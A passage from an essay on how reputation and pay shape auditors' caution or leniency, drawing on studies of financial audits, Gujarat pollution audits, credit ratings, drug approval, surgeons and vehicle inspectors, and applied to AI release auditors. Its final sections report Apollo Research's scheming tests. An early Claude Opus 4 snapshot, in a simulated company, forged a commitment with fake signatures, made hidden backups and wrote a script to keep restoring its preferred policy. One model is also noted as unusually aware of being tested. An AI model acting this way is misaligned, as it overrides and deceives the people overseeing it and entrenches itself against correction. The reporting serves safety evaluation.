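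Auditing organisations usually reach their conclusions through discussion, where members' concern for their reputations can also interfere. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) studied committees whose members have career concerns and receive private information, more accurate for some than for others, before they deliberate and vote. They compared three levels of transparency in the laboratory and found, largely as their model predicted, that transparency made committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in discussion and in voting. This is a loss of information, not necessarily a bias toward caution. It suggests that publishing each auditor's opinion could make the team's joint recommendation worse, even if publishing the test results is a good idea.

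### Supervisors who judge by outcomes

Caution can get staff into trouble at a financial audit firm. An auditor who notices something odd in a client's accounts may spend extra time investigating it, and her supervisor soon learns whether there was a misstatement. Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart (2016) examined how evaluators judge staff who do this. Evaluators rewarded staff whose appropriate skepticism uncovered a misstatement, but penalised those whose equally appropriate skepticism uncovered nothing. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the study in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* and got the same result. They also tried to reduce the penalty, but failed.

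This pushes auditors toward too little caution, because here the visible error is a false alarm. Both situations can arise in AI auditing. If an evaluator asks for three more weeks of testing and finds nothing, her employer sees the cost and the empty result. If her organisation recommends a hold because of a danger that no test can rule out, nobody learns whether a release would have caused harm. The same organisation could therefore do too little investigation and also recommend too many holds.

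Rewarding auditors for justified skepticism can backfire. Shipman (2021), in a university announcement of a later study, describes three experiments that rewarded auditors for skepticism that was appropriate but costly and found no misstatement. The reward could make auditors less skeptical on later tasks, even when those tasks contained red flags. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, explains that the auditors had not expected a reward, felt that they were ahead and did not want to risk losing their gain. They became less sensitive to red flags and less willing to tell their managers about severe ones. When a supervisor gave such rewards consistently, auditors became more skeptical.

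These results also suggest problems for failure protection. Anyone judging whether a failed clearance was defensible would have to ignore the known outcome, which the evaluators in the skepticism studies did not manage to do. And if a single unexpected reward can change behavior in the wrong direction, an auditor may need to see the protection honored several times before it has the intended effect. When failures are rare, that could take many years.

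### Pay that tolerates early failure

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested whether tolerating failure makes people more willing to try something uncertain. They ran their experiments in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, with 379 subjects in all. Each subject ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best strategy was to sell a very different lemonade outside a school, but subjects could discover this only by experimenting, which usually cost them profits at first.

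| Pay scheme | Subjects | Early periods spent away from the business district | Subjects who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but low early profits end the game | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

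Subjects did best when early failures did not reduce their pay and later successes earned them money. A fixed wage also removed the penalty for failure, but subjects put in less effort, spending an average of 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 under the two basic profit-sharing schemes. Sharing profits from the start made subjects stick with what they knew, especially those who were more risk-averse.

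Subjects might have taken the pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 subjects both profit-sharing schemes and had them roll a die to decide which one applied. Of those who got the scheme that ignored early results, 69% still ended up at the school.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to auditors. The threat of ending the game resembles the threat of losing a client after a failure, and the compensation resembles failure protection. Subjects explored more when they had the compensation, even though it was worth only 250 francs in the game's currency, less than half of what a typical subject could earn in the last ten periods. However, the figures for these subjects' final locations exclude everyone whose game ended early, which was 18% of subjects without compensation and 27% with it. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's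 location after the first ten periods, the benefit of compensation was no longer statistically significant. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

The profit-sharing result does not show that success fees make auditors more cautious, because a subject who stayed in the business district kept earning a share of its profits, while an auditor on a success fee earns nothing from a hold. The subjects were also experimenting with their own business, where a bad batch of lemonade lost them some profit but taught them something, so exploring was usually a good idea. An auditor who clears a doubtful system risks other people's safety. The experiment supports the claim that softening the consequences of failure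 makes people bolder, but it did not test whether auditors should be bolder.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Much better evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the pollution regulator to change how auditors got work and were paid. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator.

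Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, and auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. The researchers infer that auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported.

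The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a modest profit.
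- Engineering colleges revisited plants without warning and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks usually came within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

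The ordinary system turned out to be badly corrupted. For particulates, an important air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% were within it according to the back-checks. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, the estimates work out as follows:

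| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 56% | 61% |
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Auditors' excess | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors under the ordinary system reported violations about a third as often as the back-checks found them, compared with about 86% as often under the reformed system.

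Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reformed system, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the reformed system responded by cutting pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. How the regulator punished plants helps explain this. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit. The average difference depends partly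 on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11. Duflo and her co-authors tentatively put the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300.

At least before the reform, reputation discouraged caution in this market. Plants that could choose their auditors preferred easy ones, so being known for leniency helped an auditor get hired. The same researchers found some evidence elsewhere that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, so some plants may have valued a credible report. Still, most auditors in Gujarat were not much like the adviser in the models, who worries mainly about a visible failure.

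Auditors did not become over-strict when plants could no longer choose them, either. Under the reformed system, they still overstated compliance by about 11 percentage points for water pollutants. They understated it by about 3 points for air pollutants, but that difference could be due to chance. The back-checks probably helped prevent over-strictness as well as leniency, since they would have exposed an invented violation as easily as a hidden one.

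The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether they depended on one another. Duflo and her co-authors argue plausibly that they did. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could simply keep the money. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, they would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants could choose the most lenient auditor.

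Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the reformed system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay scheme started, with no similar jump at the other plants. The researchers take this as a sign that the bonus made reports more accurate. But they did not randomise the bonus, and they had no first-year back-checks of the other plants. Auditors also received a new allocation of plants at the start of each year, and they may be stricter with plants that are new to them. The bonus probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

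An auditor earned that bonus by matching a second measurement, whether the measurement was good or bad news for the plant. A success fee in Gujarat might instead have paid the auditor whenever a plant it had passed got through the year without a publicised accident. Most plants that break pollution limits don't have such accidents, so the fee would have rewarded many of the false reports the trial was designed to prevent. The bonus is closer to a scoring rule than to a success fee, and it worked with results that someone could check whatever the auditor had concluded. A second team could back-check an AI auditor's test results in the same way, but not its judgement that a release would be worth the risk.

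### Rare harms and expert organisations

The Gujarat trial produced more than 13,000 readings by auditors, and a back-check could show within weeks whether a reading was right. Serious harm from AI releases is too rare for a similar trial of success fees. If a new pay scheme cut the share of cleared systems that fail from 5% to 3%, researchers would need about 1,500 cleared systems under each scheme to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If it halved a failure rate of one in a thousand, they would need about 47,000 under each. Even then, they would learn nothing from counting failures about systems that auditors had wrongly held back.

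The laboratory games avoid this problem by making every outcome common and visible. The evaluators in Milan still misjudged reporters after dozens of rounds, despite seeing the core every time. People who judge AI auditors get far less feedback, so there is little reason to expect them to do better. The stakes in the laboratory were also tiny. Nobody knows how an auditor would respond to the prospect of clearing a system that then kills people, and conscience or legal liability could matter as much as reputation.

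Gujarat's auditors were firms with real clients, which makes the trial more relevant than a game played by individuals for an hour or two. But their work was fairly routine. They measured a fixed list of pollutants against limits set by someone else, while an AI auditor often has to decide what to test and how bad a result must be to matter. The plants also had to accept their assigned auditor, and they faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. A developer in a voluntary scheme can decline an audit or ignore it. More truthful reports might change very little in such a scheme, since the dirtiest plants in Gujarat seem to have cleaned up because they expected to be punished.

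Researchers could study over-caution more directly, without waiting for disasters, by giving staff at auditing organisations the test results of several AI systems and asking how confident they would need to be before clearing each one. The researchers could tell a random half that their recommendations would be published under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. The difference in thresholds would estimate how far reputation shifts their advice. The estimate might be too low because the recommendations would not affect a real release, but the experiment would test people who work in auditing on the decision to clear a system.

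## How auditors in other industries err

Rating agencies, accountants, drug regulators, surgeons and vehicle inspectors all have to trade off two mistakes much like a wrongful clearance and a wrongful hold. In several of these professions, the law or the market changed sharply at a known date, so researchers could compare judgements before and after. The changes were not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. The studies found that some professions became too strict and others were far too lenient.

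### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative grade", which many investors are not allowed to hold. The company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. In July 2010, after many highly rated mortgage securities had failed, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Investors suing an agency now need only show that it knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly, whereas before the act they had to show that it knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. The act also let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bar an agency from rating a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate. In practice these penalties fall on ratings that were too high, because hardly anyone sues over a low rating on a borrower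 that stays solvent.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) examined 26,625 rating announcements for US corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. It found that, after allowing for the borrowers' finances, the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high after the act as before. The odds of a false warning, defined as a speculative-grade rating on a bond that doesn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the act to 0.65% after it, while the reaction to upgrades stayed the same.

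This is the closest thing to direct evidence of over-caution among paid auditors, but it depends heavily on the statistical controls. The raw share of false warnings fell from 45% to 39% because the economy was recovering and borrowers were healthier. The increase appears only when Dimitrov and colleagues compare borrowers with similar finances. Their definition of a false warning is also broad. Very few speculative-grade bonds default within a year, so almost every speculative rating counts as one, and a rise in false warnings is nearly the same finding as a fall in ratings. They got similar results with a two-year window and with only the lower speculative grades. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, before or after the act, so on this measure the agencies had no wrongful clearances to prevent.

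Some of the strictness may also have been a normal reaction to a recession. Ratings became stricter and gave more false warnings after the mild recession of 2001. But the later tightening grew as the act came closer to passing, which a recession alone wouldn't explain.

The claim that ratings became less informative is more doubtful. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam) found that ratings became more informative after the same law, except for highly complex assets. If this is right, the lower ratings could partly reflect a correction of earlier leniency. Borrowers seem to have suffered either way. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that low-rated firms cut their borrowing and investment after the act, compared with similar unrated firms.

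Dimitrov and his co-authors explain the strictness with Morris's 2001 model, in which an adviser worries about seeming biased rather than incompetent. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that an auditor is captured by the developer and clears every system, while an honest auditor would clear 80%. A clearance lowers their estimate of the probability that the auditor is honest from 50% to 44%. A hold raises it to 100%, because a captured auditor never recommends one. An honest auditor that wants to be believed next time therefore has a reason to hold doubtful systems.

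The same reasoning can make an auditor too lenient. Critics suspect evaluators with ties to effective altruism of exaggerating the dangers of AI, and an auditor under that suspicion would show its impartiality by approving a release. So even if the rating agencies did behave as Morris's model predicts, an AI auditor would become over-cautious for the same reason only if people mainly suspected it of being too close to developers.

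### Going-concern warnings

A financial auditor must include a going-concern warning in its report when it has substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year or so. Outsiders can see both kinds of error here. A 2013 review of the research by Carson and colleagues reported that 80% to 90% of American companies that got a warning didn't go bankrupt in the following year, and that 40% to 50% of companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report.

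The high survival rate doesn't necessarily mean that auditors are grossly over-cautious. If missing a bankruptcy is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary warning, auditors should warn once the chance of bankruptcy reaches 10%, so most of the warned companies may well survive. A warning can also change the outcome, because it may frighten lenders into withdrawing or push managers into raising money in time.

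Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005) found that companies that went bankrupt after December 2001 were more likely to have had a warning from their auditors than those that failed shortly before. This could mean that audits improved or that auditors simply gave more warnings. Myers, Schmidt and Wilkins (2014) examined both missed failures and unnecessary warnings. They found that smaller audit firms became more conservative and warned more companies that went on to survive, while the largest firms gave fewer unnecessary warnings without missing more failures.

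That fits poorly with the idea that the auditors with the most reputation to lose become the most cautious, because the largest firms had the best-known names and had just seen one of their peers disappear. One plausible explanation is that large firms could afford to investigate doubtful clients more thoroughly, whereas a small firm could protect itself most cheaply by adding a warning.

### Drug approval

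The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Carpenter, a political scientist, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the agency's behaviour can be explained as an effort to protect its reputation. Patients harmed by an approved drug are easy to identify, and the approval is hard to reverse, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug often don't know it exists.

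Patients do sometimes find out that a delay is harming them. In October 1988, AIDS activists who wanted faster access to experimental drugs surrounded the FDA's headquarters. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs that the agency reviewed between 1977 and 2000, Carpenter found that approval came faster for diseases with wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. This fits his account, because an organised group can make the harm done by waiting visible. It also suggests that an agency's caution depends on who can complain. Developers of frontier AI can complain loudly about a delay, but most of the people who would have used the system can't.

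Faster approval under pressure doesn't show that the usual pace is too slow, because that depends on how much harm comes from approving useless drugs and how much from rejecting good ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to estimate both in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*. By convention, a drug trial allows at most a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. They calculated the percentage that would minimise the total harm from both errors. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the convention much too strict, but between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it too lax.

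Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version, set out the details. They scored the harm of each disease between 0 and 1, where 1 is death, using data on deaths and disability in the United States. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. If those scores are used as L and G in the efficient release threshold, the FDA should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer when the chance that it works is at least

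0.07 / (0.71 + 0.07) ≈ 9%

and one for prostate cancer when the chance is at least 58%. Across 25 leading causes of death, the conventional 2.5% was too strict for 20 and too lax for 5, which were diabetes, breast cancer, prostate cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Montazerhodjat and Lo's result for pancreatic cancer depends on the strong assumption that rejecting a good drug does as much harm as the disease itself, as if an effective drug would remove all of that harm. Many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. If a good drug removed a tenth of the harm, the harm of rejecting it would score about 0.07. Their table includes a viral pneumonia with that score and a similarly small number of patients, and its best threshold is 4.5%, not far from the convention. They also used the same score for side effects in every disease, although some drugs are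 far more toxic than others.

A single bar for very different diseases would be too strict where delay is deadly and too lax where the disease is mild. It resembles the career-driven threshold F / (S + F + B), which doesn't change with the harm that a bad decision would do, but convention explains it at least as well. Montazerhodjat and Lo write that medicine took its usual error rates from other fields, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less harm than rejecting a good drug. The convention persists in the FDA's new guidance on Bayesian trials, where the first proposed design approach is still to calibrate trials to the rate of false approvals, according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

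### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on bypass surgery that showed how many of each hospital's and surgeon's patients had died. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been, but a surgeon examining a patient knows about risks that the adjustment leaves out. Turning a risky patient away therefore protects the surgeon's record. Suppose a patient has a 15% chance of dying with surgery and a 25% chance without it. The operation is worthwhile, but if the adjustment predicts only a 5% risk, the surgeon expects operating to hurt her record. If she declines and the patient dies, the death doesn't appear on her report card.

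Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after publication began. They used patients' hospital care in the previous year to measure how ill they had been. After the report cards appeared, surgeons operated on healthier patients. The number of operations and spending both rose, and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and his co-authors concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

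Looking only at the patients who had surgery would have led to the opposite conclusion, because New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by about 40% between 1989 and 1992. Part of that drop may have come from better surgery, and part from surgeons choosing easier patients. An AI auditor's record on the systems it clears could likewise look better every year because it had stopped clearing doubtful ones.

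This study is probably the strongest evidence that concern for reputation can cause harmful caution. Its data cover everyone who had a heart attack, including patients whom surgeons turned away, so they show the harm done when surgeons wrongly refused to operate. No comparable record exists for AI systems that an auditor advised against releasing. Surgeons also differ from auditors in that they perform the risky operation themselves, while an auditor can often share the blame with the developer.

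### Inflated ratings before the financial crisis

The rating agencies that may have become too strict after 2010 had been far too generous a few years earlier. They gave top ratings to large numbers of structured products, which are securities that banks built out of mortgages and other loans. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* describes how inflated ratings on thousands of these securities, from the early 2000s on, drew too much money into mortgages and fed the housing bubble. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

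Griffin and Tang (2012) compared one agency's credit ratings with its own rules, because downgrades after a historic crash don't prove that the original ratings were careless. The ratings covered 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt divided into slices of differing risk. The agency often made the AAA slice larger than its main model supported, and the deals with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated deals met only the agency's standard for AA. After correcting for both the oversized slices and the use of the AA standard, the average AAA slice had about as much protection against losses as a BBB rating required.

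A few large banks arranged most of these deals and could take their business to another agency. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied whether being able to switch agencies makes ratings worse, though in the quieter market for corporate bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated that market. A third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. They examined how the two older agencies' ratings changed where Fitch's share grew.

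Their ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. A share 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with a rating one step higher for about one firm in five. The estimate falls to one in nine, and is less certain, when each firm is compared only with itself over time. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

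Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where default was harder to predict, and found that accounting figures predicted default just as well in those industries. They argue that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring, so the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings.

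Evidence on government bonds suggests that the effect of competition on ratings depends on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

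### Vehicle inspectors and their competitors

In many places, private garages test cars' emissions, and nearly every driver wants to pass. New York State fixes the price of a test, so garages there can't attract drivers by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 New York garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, roughly one in a hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

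The effect is small, but its pattern points to deliberate leniency. It was strong for cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to cheat, and close to zero for newer ones. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. At ordinary garages, drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. New garages responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. They seem to have been bolder because they needed customers, whereas some reputational models predict that newcomers will be bolder because they want a record of good clearances.

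*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area. When a new competitor entered, older cars became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass the whole inspection at existing firms. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so existing firms rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution measured nearby increased by about 20%.

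The pass rate started to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened. The existing firms knew it was coming, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that they were building a reputation for easy passes. So these firms cared about their reputation too, but mainly among drivers. The largest change came when a monopoly gained its first competitor, which may explain the tiny effect in New York, where most garages already had rivals. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing firms, they found almost no effect there either.

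Tightening the standard doesn't necessarily help. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state lowered its emissions limits. More than half of the cars that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. A stricter rule for AI releases could fail in the same way if the people applying it also choose how to run the tests.

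Barahona and his co-authors recommend giving each area to a single inspection firm, chosen by public tender. If that isn't possible, they would assign drivers to a station and charge them for switching, which is somewhat like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a driver loses almost nothing personally if her car pollutes, while a developer can lose a great deal if its model causes a disaster and so has some reason to want an honest audit.

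### Payment, choice and blame

| Who judges | Who pays | Can the client go elsewhere? | What usually brings blame | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies, structured products before 2008 | The bank selling the product | Yes | A default, often years later | Too lenient |
| Rating agencies, corporate bonds after 2010 | The borrower | Hardly | A default after a high rating | Possibly too strict |
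| Financial auditors | The company | Yes, with some trouble | A bankruptcy without a warning | Both |
| The FDA | Taxpayers and drug companies | No | Harm from an approved drug | Depends on the disease |
| Bypass surgeons | Mostly insurers | Patients can, but surgeons can refuse them | A death soon after surgery | Too cautious with very sick patients |
| Vehicle inspectors | The driver | Yes, easily | Getting caught cheating | Too lenient |

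Who pays an auditor doesn't by itself explain whether the auditor is cautious or lenient. Borrowers paid the rating agencies both before 2008 and after 2010. Drug companies also pay the FDA a large fee to review an application, but they owe it whether or not the agency approves the drug, and no one else can give them permission to sell it in the United States.

The client's ability to leave explains more. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every publicly issued corporate bond in the United States, even if the borrower refuses to pay. A bank selling a structured product could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information the agency needed. Vehicle inspectors in Chile became lenient when drivers got an alternative, and the New York garages with no outside customers did not respond to competitors. Still, choice isn't always harmful. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), cited by Becker and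 Milbourn, found that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether the short-term forecasts were right.

Blame also has to reach the person who made the judgement. A death after surgery is immediate and can be traced to the surgeon, but nobody can trace a child's asthma to the garage that passed a particular car. Bond ratings fall between these cases, because an agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures. A long delay makes auditors less afraid of wrongly clearing something, while a client who is wrongly held back is displeased at once.

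By these criteria, AI auditors don't clearly belong to either group. Under a voluntary scheme the developer can usually choose another auditor or none, which favours leniency. Some failures, such as a jailbreak in the first week, appear quickly and might embarrass the auditor. Others may take years to appear, and the public will probably blame the developer first. An AI auditor would be most likely to show the over-caution seen among surgeons if developers couldn't replace it and its name was publicly attached to each clearance.

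### Liability and reputation

In several of these cases, we can't tell whether people feared for their reputation or feared the courts. Dimitrov and his co-authors tried to separate the two using Fitch's market share. Where Fitch was weak, the older agencies had more future profit to protect, and the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold after the Dodd-Frank Act. In other industries they rose only 1.35 times. The researchers take this as a sign that the agencies were protecting their reputations. But the SEC also gained the power to bar an agency from rating a class of securities, and a ban would cost the agency more where its profits were higher. Either fear could therefore explain the pattern, and the act may have worked by making a loss of reputation more expensive.

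Andersen's collapse is equally hard to interpret. Federal prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002 for destroying documents about Enron, and many clients left before a jury convicted it in June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the business had already collapsed. Other auditors could have learned that a bad audit ruins a firm's reputation or that it leads to prosecution, and either lesson could have led them to issue more warnings.

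The surgeons provide a cleaner test, because the report cards published new information without changing malpractice law. The FDA's case is also fairly informative, since patients generally can't sue it for approving a bad drug, though Congress can punish it in other ways. The right remedy depends on whether an auditor fears damage to its reputation or lawsuits. A contract that protects its future work after a reasonable failure would ease the first fear, but would do little about lawsuits from victims, who haven't signed the contract.

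### Why financial auditors may not take contingent fees

American law doesn't let a company pay its financial auditor more for a favourable opinion. Under Rule 2-01 of the SEC's Regulation S-X, an accountant is not independent if it receives a contingent fee from a company it audits. The rule defines a fee as contingent if "no fee will be charged unless a specified finding or result is attained", or if the amount otherwise depends on the finding or result. Fees may still vary with the complexity of the work, and those fixed by courts or other public authorities don't count as contingent.

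Investors rely on an auditor's opinion but don't choose the auditor or negotiate its pay. If a company could pay its auditor an extra $100,000 for a clean opinion, the auditor could secure the money by giving one, and investors would learn less from the opinion.

A fee that depends on later events is different in principle, because the auditor can't earn it just by signing, but the difference can be small in practice. If a company promised its auditor a bonus for giving a clean opinion, payable only if the company then survived a year, most of the money would still reward the clean opinion, just as most of a success fee rewards clearance. The SEC's rule doesn't apply to AI auditors, but a success fee would seem to meet its definition of a contingent fee, because it pays nothing after a hold. AI evaluators have had to set their own rules on pay.

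The company could instead promise to pay the bonus if the company survives, whatever the auditor says. The opinion would no longer determine the fee directly, but a warning might scare off lenders and make failure more likely, so the auditor would still have a reason not to warn. The auditor would also have a financial interest in its client's survival, which other parts of the same rule restrict. A bonus for accuracy, like the one in Gujarat, avoids both problems when someone independent can check the finding.

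Rating agencies faced no such ban, and in structured finance their pay came close to a fee for clearance. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies and pay the full fee only to the one with the most favourable view. In June 2008 the three largest agencies agreed with the attorney general of New York to charge for their initial review of mortgage securities even if the bank then chose another agency.

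## What AI auditors have recommended, and what developers did

An auditor can be over-cautious about release only if it takes a position on release, and AI auditors seldom do so in public. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend. Its *Scheming research* summarizes 16 assessments that Apollo contributed to developers' system cards between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo doesn't recommend releasing or withholding a model in any of the summaries.

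Seven of them are broadly reassuring. In July 2026, for example, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" than its comparison models. Eight mainly describe troubling behavior without judging the overall risk. For instance, Meta's Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model Apollo had seen before. In one case, in February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

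Summaries this short can leave out advice. The one for Claude Opus 4 omits Apollo's advice against deploying the version it had tested, so the list may also omit advice from other assessments.

These summaries come closest to clearing a model when they find it no riskier than earlier ones, but that baseline changes with each new model. If every model were 10% riskier than the last, an auditor could truthfully report no substantial increase twelve times in a row while the risk tripled. To notice the increase, an auditor would need to keep comparing new models with the same old one.

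METR measures how much models can do on their own. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it does this to understand their capabilities and to try out arrangements for outside evaluation. It also reviews developers' own risk assessments. Its best-known recent conclusion, reported in November 2026, concerns how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, not whether to release one. NPR describes the alarm this caused among people who fear that AI will soon build its successors without human help. Holding back any single model would not address that concern.

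Britain's AI Security Institute describes its job as informing governments. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, states the aim as measuring capabilities that may pose risks. The institute has also warned that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety."

The US government may come closer to judging releases, but its conclusions are mostly secret. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the government's framework as a way to evaluate which frontier models companies can release. The government handed over 132 pages of records after the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested them and sued. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that almost nobody knew what the framework contained. The framework is voluntary,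 so even an unfavorable verdict would presumably be only advice.

The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform deployment decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. A committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The adviser in the economic models resembles the Safety Advisory Group more than any outside auditor.

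### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo's tests run a model as an agent in a simulated company, usually give it a goal such as promoting renewable energy, and let it discover that the people in charge want something else. The milder version of the prompt only states the goal, the "strong nudge" version adds that nothing else matters, and one test gives no goal.

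In a simulation set at an invented farming company, the early snapshot forged a binding commitment to animal welfare, including signatures from regulators and shareholders. It also drafted a press release announcing the commitment, made hidden backups and wrote a script to keep restoring its preferred policy. The script was faulty and would probably have failed even in the simulation.

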